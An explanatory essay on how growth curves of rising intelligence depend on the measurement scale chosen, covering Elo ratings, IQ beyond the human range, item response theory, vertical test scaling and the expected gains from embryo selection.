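# Growth curves for enhanced and superhuman intelligence, and whether intelligence fits on one scale

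## What is being plotted when someone draws a curve of rising intelligence?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which minds produce more capable minds, which then produce minds more capable still. Forecasters usually draw it as a curve, with time or number of generations on the horizontal axis and level of intelligence on the vertical axis. They disagree about whether the line flattens, stays straight or bends upward.

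The statistician I. J. Good, who gave the "intelligence explosion" its name, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

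*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that Good's argument assumes the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building machines than the one before. But "better" only ranks the machines, without measuring how much they improve. If they were rated 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last, they would keep improving for ever without ever reaching 120. An intelligence explosion therefore needs a further premise about the size of successive gains.

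Other writers have applied the same reasoning to people. In *The biointelligence explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) imagined humans as "recursively self-improving organic robots" who rewrite their own genetic code in a feedback loop. A forum post, *The biological intelligence explosion*, describes a loop in which genetic engineering produces cleverer genetic engineers, who find better edits. In the post, adult researchers treat themselves. One reader replied that if each generation instead enhances its children as embryos, about 20 years pass before the children can help with the next round. The post also predicts that people will hit limits well before computers do, since a human brain has to fit a human body and run on neurons.

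The post infers exponential growth for AI from the fact that each generation's progress builds on the level already reached. This doesn't follow, because gains can depend on the current level and still shrink as it rises, if the remaining improvements are harder to find.

### Four ways to continue from the same first step

The worked example in the table shows how much the missing premise matters. Every schedule starts at 100 and gains 20 in the first generation. A generation is one round of minds producing their improved successors.

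| Growth | Level after n generations | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 + 20·log₂(1 + n) | 120 | 132 | 140 | 146 | 152 |
| Linear | 100 + 20n | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
| Exponential | 100 · 1.2^n | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 249 |
| Doubly exponential | 100 · 1.2^(2^n − 1) | 120 | 173 | 358 | 1,541 | about 28,500 |

In logarithmic growth, each equal gain takes a fixed multiple of the input or time that the last one took. Here the first 20 points take one generation, the next 20 take two, and the 20 after that take four. Linear growth adds a fixed amount each time, and exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor. In doubly exponential growth, the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially, so the multiplying factor keeps rising. In this example the factor squares at every step, from 1.2 to 1.44, 2.07, 4.3 and then 18.5.

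After one generation, the schedules are identical. After two, the linear and exponential ones differ by 4 points, which a modest measurement error would hide. By the fifth generation, the highest figure is nearly 190 times the lowest. Someone with only one or two generations of data has very little evidence for choosing between the schedules, and their forecast depends mostly on the rule they assumed.

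The horizontal axis can show either generations or calendar time. Converting generations to dates requires the generation time, which is how long one turn of the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples ranging from decades (inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology) to months (improving the main training phase of an AI model) to seconds (redesigning the software wrapped around a model). If the generation time changes along the way, the curve has a different shape when plotted against calendar time than when plotted against generations.

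In the extreme case this produces singular growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held throughout. Suppose the linear schedule adds 20 per generation, the first generation lasts two years, and each later one lasts half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into four years, and the value passes every finite number before the four years are up. With a fixed generation time, even the doubly exponential schedule has a finite value on every date. According to the essay, probably no one in the field expects a real process to reach infinity, since the equation would stop fitting first.

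### What the numbers are numbers of

All of this arithmetic treats 100 and 120 as amounts of something. Psychologists have long debated when numbers can be treated this way. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured, and after seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means. To resolve the dispute, the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that scales be sorted by how far their numbers can be changed without losing what they represent.

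An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness, but any other increasing numbers would work as well, because the gap between 3 and 4 means only "harder". On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal, and they stay equal in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios change in the conversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* introduces the subject with the mistake of calling an object at 60 °C twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the two temperatures are 140 and 86. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale, and it shows that the hotter object is about 10% hotter.

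Saying that the gains are getting bigger or smaller requires an interval scale, on which differences can be compared. A ratio scale is needed to say that each generation is 20% more intelligent than its parents. On an interval scale the zero is arbitrary, so one may subtract 50 from every figure in the exponential schedule. The growth rates then become 40%, 34% and 31% instead of a constant 20%. The gains still rise by a fifth each time, so the curve still bends upward.

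An ordinal scale doesn't determine the curve's bend either. Suppose we replace every score x in the table with 100 + 20·log(x/100), taking the logarithm to base 1.2. This changes neither the minds nor their ranking. But the exponential schedule becomes 120, 140, 160, 180, 200, the same as the original linear schedule. The linear schedule becomes 120, 137, 152, 164, 176, with shrinking gains, and the doubly exponential one becomes 120, 160, 240, 400, 720, with gains that only double at each step.

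Stevens wrote that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales". IQ, for instance, expresses a person's position among other people. He did not want to ban averages and standard deviations on such scales, since they often lead to fruitful results, but he warned that they go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his scheme as a guide for statistical software. Their objection does not solve the relabelling problem, because a curve's shape still carries information only if something fixes the spacing of the marks on its axis.

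### Chess on three axes

Chess offers a cleaner case than intelligence, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. The Elo system, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between ratings:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Beneath this formula lies the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo first set out for chess in 1928 and which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. It assigns each player a positive strength, and

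probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

The odds of A beating B are then the ratio of their strengths. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect the arguments for this form. One argument starts by requiring that odds multiply. If A is a 2 to 1 favourite over B, and B is a 3 to 1 favourite over C, then A should be a 6 to 1 favourite over C. Requiring this of every trio of players leads to the Bradley-Terry formula.

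If strength equals 10^(rating/400), the second formula becomes the first. An Elo rating is therefore 400 times the base-10 logarithm of playing strength, plus an arbitrary constant. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no predictions, so *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which applies the same scale to language models, describes it as one "on which only differences are meaningful". This makes Elo an interval scale, while strength, measured in odds, behaves as a ratio scale, because doubling it doubles the player's odds of beating any opponent.

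If a chess program gains 100 Elo points a year while its opponent stays at 2,000, its odds against that opponent multiply by 10^(100/400), or about 1.78, each year.

| Year | Elo rating | Odds against the fixed opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 2,200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 2,300 | 5.62 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
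| 5 | 2,500 | 17.8 to 1 | 95% |

The three columns describe the same games, but progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, while the expected score rises by less each year and flattens out below 100%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* criticizes papers that contrast chess with other fields on the basis that chess programs improve "only" linearly. It says those papers could as easily have reported exponential improvement by quoting odds.

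Strength measures a player's odds of winning. The essay calls it a more fundamental measure than Elo, and it has a true zero and a plain meaning. But a player whose odds against every opponent are ten times another player's does not necessarily understand chess ten times as well, whatever that would mean, and no game results could show whether they do.

Even the relation between Elo ratings and odds depends partly on which curve is chosen. The formula above uses a logistic curve to turn a rating gap into a probability. A rival model, Thurstone–Mosteller, uses the normal distribution, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually fit data very similarly. They diverge at large rating gaps. Elo originally assumed that each player's performance varies normally with a standard deviation of 200 points. On that assumption, a 100-point gap gives an expected score of 64%, just as the logistic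 curve does. At 1,000 points, which is ten years of the program's progress, the logistic curve gives odds of about 316 to 1 and the normal curve about 4,900 to 1. A forecaster who extends the scale far beyond the opponents used to build it relies on the part of the curve that the data constrain least.

A single number may also fail to describe a player. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on chess-playing neural networks, rated its models in two ways. A model called Matilda was rated 3,009 based only on its games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to play at 2,000, and 2,674 based on all 64,746 games among the models. The 335-point gap is a nearly sevenfold difference in odds. It arises partly because some players do better against particular opponents than a single rating would predict. Matilda finished first by both methods, though, and the paper treats its ranking as more reliable than its ratings.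 Even in a game with clear rules and this much data, it is easier to rank players than to measure how far apart they are.

### Growth and quantity

Some features of a curve survive a change of scale. Taking logarithms can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it cannot put a limit on a quantity that rises without one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this to argue that singular growth is less of an artefact of the scale than the other shapes, because a measure that passes every finite level by a certain date also does so on a logarithmic scale. This does not hold when one scale has a ceiling and the other has none. The essay's example is a machine's average time between failures, which can go to infinity on the day its success rate reaches 100%. Perfect reliability at a set of tasks is not infinite capability, since a better machine might still do harder tasks.

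The difficulty starts earlier for intelligence than for chess because people don't agree on what should count as winning. One researcher may rank minds by how many tasks they can do and another by how efficiently they learn new ones, and both must decide how to weigh abilities such as mathematics and judgement about people. Even if researchers agreed on all of that, they could only rank minds, not tell whether the step from the tenth mind to the eleventh equals the step from the eleventh to the twelfth.

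Temperature once had the same problem. The physicist Ernst Mach observed in 1896 that thermometer fluids expand at different rates that are not linearly related, so equal steps on one thermometer are unequal on another. He held that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people choose a standard. Realists about measurement reply that scientists could not speak of accuracy or error unless there were a true value. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that when two attributes jointly produce an effect, as the temperature and pressure of a gas determine its volume, the ordering of the effects alone can justify a scale with meaningful intervals for both attributes, if it meets certain conditions. Whether an attribute is a quantity can therefore be partly a matter of evidence.

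Anyone who forecasts rising intelligence has to establish both that intelligence is a quantity and how fast it grows. Data on successive generations can help measure the growth rate only after someone has fixed the size of a unit. Showing that intelligence is a quantity requires evidence that a unit means the same thing at the top of the scale as at the bottom, which more points along the curve will not provide.

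## What does an IQ score mean above the human range?

An IQ score expresses a person's rank among other people, so the highest possible score belongs to someone who outranks everyone else. Among the 8 billion people now alive, that score is about 195. IQ is also the number people most often use to describe enhanced human intelligence. Someone might forecast, for example, that gene editing will produce people with an IQ of 200 and later 300, both of which are above that limit.

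### From raw score to IQ

On the WISC-V, the fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a child first earns a raw score on each subtest, such as the number of puzzles solved. The tester looks up in a table how that score ranks among children of the same age in a sample the publisher tested earlier. That rank becomes a scaled score, on a scale with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 3. The tester adds up seven scaled scores and uses another table to convert the total to an IQ, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. In a sample *WISC-V Score Report*, scaled scores totalling 67 become an IQ of 97, with a 95% confidence interval from 91 to 103. This puts the child at the 42nd percentile.

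Ranks are converted to IQ scores using the normal curve, which is bell-shaped. Someone who does better than 84% of people gets 115, because 84% of a normal curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its mean. Someone who does better than 97.7% gets 130. This procedure would turn almost any set of raw scores into a bell curve, so the bell curve of IQ isn't evidence of how intelligence varies. The step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because of the choice of curve.

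An IQ score also depends on the comparison group. If every child in one generation outperformed every child in the last, a test publisher who used the new children as the reference sample would still report an average IQ of 100. A curve showing IQ rising across generations makes sense only if the forecaster compares every generation with the same sample.

### Mental age

The older definition, which gave the intelligence quotient its name, divides mental age by chronological age and multiplies by 100. A six-year-old who scores like the average nine-year-old has a ratio IQ of 150. A six-year-old with a ratio IQ of 300 would score like the average 18-year-old.

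At 12, the same child would need to score like the average 36-year-old. But average test scores stop rising around the start of adulthood, so a mental age of 36 means no better performance than a mental age of 20. We could instead compare the child with the few people whose ratio IQ has reached 200, and say that the 12-year-old should perform like one of them at 18, but by the time the child is 18, there is no one left to compare with.

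Height has the same problem, but there it is easier to check. *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* (Schulz and Nicewander, 1997) used records of boys' heights from age 3 to 18. The average was 116.4 cm at six and 178.1 cm at 18. A six-year-old as tall as the average 18-year-old would have a "height quotient" of 300. He would be 13.4 standard deviations above the average for his age, which is almost exactly what an IQ of 300 means on the modern definition. We couldn't use his quotient to predict his height at 12, because that would require an average height for boys aged 36, which doesn't exist. We could still measure his height directly with a tape measure, but ratio IQ comes with no such direct measurement.

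Measuring growth in years also makes average growth linear by definition. The boys' average height rose by 7.3 cm between the ages of 3 and 4 and by only 1 cm between 17 and 18, but in age equivalents both count as one year. Nobody can therefore use a mental-age scale to find out whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. The choice of unit also affects the spread. Between 14 and 18, the standard deviation of the boys' heights fell from 7.9 to 6.5 cm, but in age equivalents it rose from 1.8 to 3.9 years.

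### Where the ranking ends

On the modern definition, each IQ above 100 corresponds to a degree of rarity.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | Share of people at or above it, if the normal curve holds |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 210 | 7.3 | 1 in 9 trillion |
| 300 | 13.3 | 1 in 10^40 |

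Ranking everyone who has ever lived, perhaps 100 billion people, would extend the IQ scale only to about 201. No human population could be large enough to serve as the comparison group for an IQ of 300.

Real tests reach their limit at much lower scores, because publishers test hundreds or thousands of people, not billions. One set of Scandinavian norms for a children's intelligence test came from 660 children aged 6 to 16, or about 60 for each year of age. Ranking first among 60 children corresponds to an IQ of about 132. Publishers can smooth their tables across ages and extend them upward, but the further they extend them, the more the scores depend on the assumed curve rather than on the children they tested.

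Tests also run out of questions. On the WISC-V, the highest ordinary scaled score is 19, three standard deviations above the mean, and two children who both reach it may differ a great deal. *WISC-V Technical Report 6 Extended Norms* describes new tables that Pearson, the test's publisher, made after requests from the National Association for Gifted Children. They raise the maximum to 28 on subtests and 210 on composite scores. A composite can be more extreme than the subtests in it because few people who excel on one subtest excel equally on all the others. Still, a score of 210 would be the rank of one person in 9 trillion, so it can't be a rank that anyone has observed. The extended tables may serve their purpose of separating very able children, but the size of the gaps between those children's scores comes from the rule used to extend the scale.

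Testers can raise a test's ceiling in many ways. They can allow 30 seconds for a problem that takes a very able person half an hour, count the wrong attempts before someone solves it, or make pattern puzzles harder by combining more rules. Any of these methods could rank an engineered person above the best unenhanced human, and rank two engineered people against each other. But the tester would still have to decide how many IQ points to award for an extra rule or one fewer wrong attempt, so two testers could score the same performance at 250 and 600.

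### Maize, minerals and Michell's challenge

Plant breeders seem to avoid this difficulty. If they produce maize with more protein than any existing plant, they can state its protein content in standard deviations above the old average, even when no natural plant would ever come close. If the old crop averaged 10% protein with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a new variety 13.3 standard deviations above the mean has 23.3% protein. Why not describe an engineered person in the same way?

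Protein can be weighed, so one standard deviation of protein is a certain number of grams, and a gram is the same in the new variety as in the old. One standard deviation of IQ, however, is a distance along a ranking of people. IQ is like the Mohs hardness scale, which is also a ranking. A new material that scratches diamond goes above 10, but no scratch test could determine whether it belongs at 11 or 50.

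Better scoring might fix this if intelligence were a quantity like protein and IQ were just a poor measure of it. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, argues that psychologists have assumed intelligence is a quantity without testing whether it is. Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon, wrote that it did not, strictly speaking, measure intelligence, but sorted people into "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for American use, underlined those words in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside them.

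Michell thinks mental abilities form what he calls a heterogeneous order, in which the steps differ in kind. Length differs because adding a metre to ten metres adds the same amount as adding a metre to a hundred. His example of a heterogeneous order, taken from Kant, is the series human, primate, mammal, vertebrate, animal. Each term is more general than the last, but what separates humans from other primates differs in kind from what separates primates from other mammals, so neither difference is larger. Similarly, a child who moves from counting to fractions acquires different knowledge and strategies from a student who moves from algebra to calculus, and Michell sees no common unit for comparing the two steps.

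If Michell is right, better tests will not produce an interval scale of intelligence. He also expects different causal laws to apply at different degrees of a heterogeneous order, so a method that improves ability at one level might do nothing at another. There would then be no reason to expect a growth rule such as "each generation gains 20 points" to hold at every level.

I find his case stronger as a demand for evidence than as a proof that intelligence is not a quantity.

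Temperature is a quantity even though water passes through qualitatively different states as it warms, from ice to liquid to steam. Michell accepts this example and attributes the states to the water, not to its temperature. Similarly, a single property of brains might vary in amount and make different skills possible at different levels. Michell answers that nobody has identified such a property and that psychometricians, the specialists in mental testing, bear the burden of proof. *Causal Rasch models* responds to him with analogies between a thermometer and a reading test. *What are we really measuring?*, which is more sympathetic to Michell, describes his critique as "largely ignored rather than refuted".

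### People and questions on one axis

Many modern tests no longer depend on ranks alone. Item response theory estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, from patterns of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the person has a 50% chance. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.72. Apart from the choice of units, this is the Elo formula from chess, with a question in place of the opponent.

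The model can place someone above the human range without ranking them in a population. If the best human solves problems of a certain difficulty 5% of the time and an engineered person solves them half the time, the engineered person's ability is 2.9 units higher. But we can't estimate the difficulty of a problem from human answers if no human ever solves it. Going further requires a chain of groups, with each new group tested on some problems that both it and the group below solve some of the time.

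The units depend on the link function, the assumed curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability of success. In the table below, five successive generations attempt the same kind of problem. The logistic column uses the formula above, the next column uses a normal curve, and the last gives the odds of success.

| Generation | Chance of success | Ability, logistic link | Ability, normal link | Odds of success |
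|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 73% | 1 | 0.62 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 88% | 2 | 1.18 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 95% | 3 | 1.67 | 20 |
| 5 | 98% | 4 | 2.10 | 55 |

All three columns describe the same answers to the same problems, but the gains are constant in the logistic column, shrink in the normal one and multiply in the last.

With data from many questions of varying difficulty, an analyst can test which link function fits best, but only by assuming that the curve has the same shape for every question. That assumption is optional. Mokken scaling drops it, and recovers only the order of the test-takers, not the intervals between them.

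Even a perfect fit leaves a choice open. As Schulz and Nicewander report, the psychometrician Frederic Lord pointed out in 1980 that one can transform the ability scale, change the link function to match, and predict exactly the same answers. For instance, replacing θ with e^θ and b with e^b turns the logistic formula into

probability of a correct answer = ability / (ability + difficulty)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. Linear growth on the old scale becomes exponential growth on the new one, as with Elo ratings and odds, and no test result could support one description over the other.

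### Testing for equal intervals

Advocates of the Rasch model make the strongest claim for item response theory. The model uses the one-parameter formula and requires every question to separate stronger from weaker test-takers equally sharply. *Child development with the D-score* lists an interval scale among the model's advantages when it fits the data, and notes that the estimated difference between two people then doesn't depend on how hard the test was. Many testing programmes use more flexible models that let questions differ in sharpness, so one unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by different amounts on different questions.

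The claim rests on Luce and Tukey's result that when two attributes jointly produce an effect, the order of the effects alone can sometimes justify measuring the attributes on an interval scale. Here the attributes are a student's ability and a question's difficulty, and the effect is the chance of a correct answer. One of the conditions is called double cancellation. Suppose weak students do better on question Y than average students do on question X, and average students do better on question Z than strong students do on Y. If ability and easiness add together, we can add the two comparisons and cancel the average students and question Y, which appear on both sides. Weak students must then do better on Z than strong students do on X. If they don't, ability and easiness do not add together in this way.

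Student and Read (2025), in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, turned this into a practical test. They counted how often real answers broke the conditions, allowing for chance, and compared the count with answers simulated from the Rasch model. With 250 test-takers, the method could barely detect violations. With 1,000, it rejected 97% of simulated datasets in which questions differed widely in how sharply they separated stronger from weaker test-takers, and wrongly rejected 3% of those that followed the Rasch model.

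They then applied it to the answers of 1,000 students to 24 mathematics questions from the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test. The violation rate was 8.1%, while the highest rate in 100 simulated datasets was 6.9%. The questions failed, even though the usual statistics for checking a Rasch model indicated a good fit. This was only one section of one test, which its makers had apparently not designed to give equal intervals. But the result shows that researchers can test the interval assumption, and that the usual checks can miss a failure.

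Michell suggests how an item response model could fit even if the ability being tested is not a quantity. Mathematical ability, for example, might be a ladder of distinct skills, each of which includes the ones below. A person on the fifth rung would pass the first five questions and fail the rest. With some careless slips and lucky guesses, the answers may fit an item response model, which would assign distances between the rungs according to how often people slip. Specialists have not settled whether item response models can provide interval measures. *All metrics are equal, but some metrics are more equal than others*, a systematic review from 2018, found three incompatible positions in the literature: only Rasch models can, other item response models can too, or none of them can.

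Even a test that passed every check would measure only how well people answer its own questions. As in chess, doubling someone's odds of success doesn't show that their ability has doubled, much less their intelligence.

### Milliseconds, digits and words

Another reply to the maize argument is that some mental tests have physical units or natural counts. Reaction time is measured in milliseconds, digit span in the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing them once, and vocabulary in words. All three correlate with the general factor, the single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among mental tests. One could therefore predict how someone far above the human range would perform on them, in units as concrete as grams of protein.

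Suppose, using round numbers, that digit span averages 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that its correlation with the general factor is 0.4. For someone 13.3 standard deviations above the mean on that factor, the predicted span is 7 + 0.4 × 13.3 × 1.5, or about 15 digits. This prediction assumes that a relationship found among ordinary people stays linear far outside their range, and nobody has data to check that.

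We also learn little about intelligence from the prediction. Memory athletes have trained their digit spans into the hundreds without becoming superintelligent, so a span of 15 can't be what would make an IQ of 300 remarkable. Counting digits or words also doesn't ensure that equal intervals represent equal differences in ability. Learning 1,000 more words transforms what a person can say in a language if they know 2,000, but is barely noticeable if they know 30,000.

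Reaction time has a true zero, so "twice as fast" is meaningful, but it means only that the person takes half as long. A language model can answer twice as quickly on better hardware without any change in its answers. Speed does affect what a mind can get done, and someone who thought a thousand times faster would have a great advantage. But how much intelligence a given speedup is worth depends on the task, so it can't be calculated from reaction times alone.

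### Joining tests for different ages

Schools face a practical version of the problem of measuring across generations. Education officials want to know how much children learn each year, but eight-year-olds and 13-year-olds take different tests. In vertical scaling, neighbouring grades answer some of the same questions, which lets testers link the grades in a chain and put all the tests on one scale.

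In 1925 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a method he called absolute scaling. Briggs, in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, illustrates it with simulated answers from 500 students in each of two grades. On the easiest question given to both grades, 77% of third-graders and 86% of fourth-graders succeed. Those percentages are 0.32 standard deviations apart on a normal curve. On the hardest, 25% and 36% succeed, a gap of 0.31. Because the two gaps are nearly equal, one can place both grades on a single scale by shifting the fourth-grade distribution up by about that amount.

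Thurstone had to assume that ability follows a normal curve within each grade. This assumption is stronger than the one IQ scoring makes, because a single scale has to make both grades normal at once, and data can contradict it. If the assumption holds, that is a reason to prefer Thurstone's scale to an arbitrary relabelling. It doesn't prove that a unit means the same in both grades, because ability need not be normally distributed.

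Whether able children appear to pull away from their classmates as they get older can depend on the method used to scale their test scores. *A comparison of developmental scales based on Thurstone methods and item response theory* (Williams, Pommerich and Thissen, 1998) applied several methods to the same mathematics test results from North Carolina. Every method showed average performance rising from grade 3 to grade 8. The spread among students generally fell with age under Thurstone's 1925 procedure, rose slightly under one version of a procedure he published in 1938, and showed no consistent pattern under item response theory.

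Schulz and Nicewander reproduced this kind of disagreement with invented students whose true scores they controlled. On the item response scale, average ability rose by less each year and the spread among students stayed constant. When they converted the same students' scores to grade equivalents, which express performance as the school grade where it is typical, growth became steady and the spread roughly tripled between grades 1 and 12.

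School test scales mostly show growth slowing as children get older. *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) compared 16 American states. The average gain in reading fell from 0.55 standard deviations between grades 3 and 4 to 0.29 between grades 7 and 8, and in mathematics from 0.53 to 0.33. The states differed widely, with estimates of the reading gain between grades 3 and 4 ranging from 0.33 to 1.29.

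Some of the variation may reflect differences in teaching or test content, but scaling methods alone can produce a good deal of it. In *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Modeling to the Creation of a Vertical Score Scale*, Briggs and Weeks (2009) built eight scales from the same Colorado reading tests, each using a combination of methods that specialists would defend. Growth slowed on all eight, but the amount of measured growth differed substantially. Allowing for guessing and for differences in how sharply questions separated stronger from weaker students stretched the scale, while one way of estimating students' scores compressed it. When Briggs and Weeks used the scales to estimate how much each school had contributed to its students' progress, the results correlated at 0.95 on average, so the choice of method affected the order of the schools much less than the amount of measured growth.

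In two of the states in Dadey and Briggs's comparison, results from the linked tests had implied that students in a higher grade knew less than students in the grade below. Officials and their contractors adjusted the higher grade's scores to fit a smooth trend. Dadey and Briggs note that if such adjustments are legitimate, people could produce any pattern of growth they liked.

Measured growth also depends on which questions the two groups share. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* (Student, Briggs and Davis, 2025) linked mathematics tests for grades 3 to 7 using the Rasch model. Growth looked much larger when the shared questions came from the upper grade's material than from the lower grade's. Upper-grade questions also seemed less likely to work in the same way for both groups, perhaps because the younger students had not yet been taught the material.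 Researchers linking several generations of enhanced people would face this choice at every step. If they always took the shared problems from the more advanced generation's work, any exaggeration of growth would accumulate along the chain.

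## How much could selection or gene editing add in each human generation?

After choosing a scale for intelligence, a forecaster still needs to know how far each generation moves along it. The most direct way to raise the next human generation's intelligence is to choose which embryo to implant, or to edit its DNA. Breeders have selected plants and animals for more than a hundred generations, and their records show what happens to the gains as selection continues.

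Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Geneticists estimate the effects by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test scores or years of schooling. Adding up the estimates gives a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from a person's DNA:

polygenic score = sum over all variants of (copies the person carries × estimated effect of one copy)

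Siblings have different scores because each parent passes on a random half of their DNA. When a couple has several embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic can score each one and implant the one with the highest score.

### The best of n embryos

To estimate how much embryo selection could add, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) assumed in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half the population's 15. We would expect this if additive genetic differences account for half the variance in IQ and the genetic score captures all of them. Full siblings have half the population's additive genetic variance, so the variance among the embryos is a quarter of 15², which gives a standard deviation of 7.5.

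The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) attributes their figures to a simulation of 10 million couples. We can check them without a simulation because statisticians know how far, on average, the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean.

| Selection | Expected gain in standard deviations | Multiplied by 7.5 | Shulman and Bostrom's figure (IQ points) |
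|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, for 5 generations | 7.7 | 58 | under 65 |
| Best of 10, for 10 generations | 15.4 | 115 | under 130 |

The single-generation figures match and show steeply diminishing returns. The first ten embryos add 11.5 points, the next 90 add 7.3, and the 900 after that add 5.5. This is slower than logarithmic growth, in which every tenfold increase would add the same amount. Each additional embryo is less likely to beat all the earlier ones, and the margin is probably smaller when it does. The chance is 1 in 11 for the eleventh embryo and 1 in 1,001 for the 1,001st.

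Embryos from the same parents are also fairly alike. With the same spread, two siblings differ by only 8.4 points on average in the genetic part of their IQ (*My sister is smarter than me*, 2016).

### How well current scores work

Real polygenic scores miss most of the relevant variation. The expected gain depends on the square root of the share of variance that a score explains:

gain = expected best of n × 15 × √(share of variance explained / 2)

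A score can also predict well among strangers because it picks up variants that are common in families or ethnic groups whose social position helps them do well. This doesn't help in choosing between siblings, since they share a family. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore stresses the need to validate scores within families, for example by checking whether the sibling with the higher score has more of the trait.

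By that standard, polygenic scores from 2022 explain 4.9% of the variance in IQ, according to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. The formula then gives a gain of 3.6 points for the best of ten embryos. The essay estimates that even an ideal score built by the same method would explain only about 14% of the variance. In its simulation of 100,000 families, the best of ten embryos would then gain about 6 points. One person's results on two sittings of an IQ test can differ by 8 points. An older analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper limit at 9 points because it used an estimate from unrelated people that common variants explain 33% of the variance.

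Companies already sell such scores. *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 essay by the co-founder of a genetics company, says that the startup Heliospect quietly began offering them two years earlier. *The practical guide to superbabies* helps parents compare the services. A competitor, Herasight, has an online calculator, and a reader commenting at Aporia, a web magazine, mentions a 9-point advantage from ten embryos. By the formula above, that requires a score that explains about 30% of the variance within families, which is about six times the 2022 figure and twice the supposed ceiling of 14%. Either the score behind the 9 points uses information that the ceiling leaves out, or one of the estimates is wrong. A reader's comment is weak evidence, and independent tests on siblings would be much better.

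All these figures assume that the chosen embryo leads to a birth. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* notes that IVF patients typically have about five embryos, some of which fail to survive freezing or to implant. With the best score available in 2016, the theoretical gain from ten embryos was about 3 points. After accounting for losses in two groups of real patients, the analysis gave an expected gain of only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

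### Why repeated selection does better

With a perfect score, choosing the best of 1,000 embryos would add 24 points to a couple's child. Choosing the best of ten embryos for each of the couple's four parents, then for each member of the couple, and then for their child would take only 70 embryos and would add up to 35 points. Each round recombines the DNA of the parents chosen in the previous round, so the next embryos vary around a higher average.

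Breeders summarise this process in the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed their generation's average, and the response is how far their children exceed that same average. Heritability here means the share of variation that comes from additive genetic effects. If the average is 100, the chosen parents average 115 and heritability is 0.5, the children will average 107.5. If breeders then choose parents averaging 15 points above the new average, the grandchildren will average 115.

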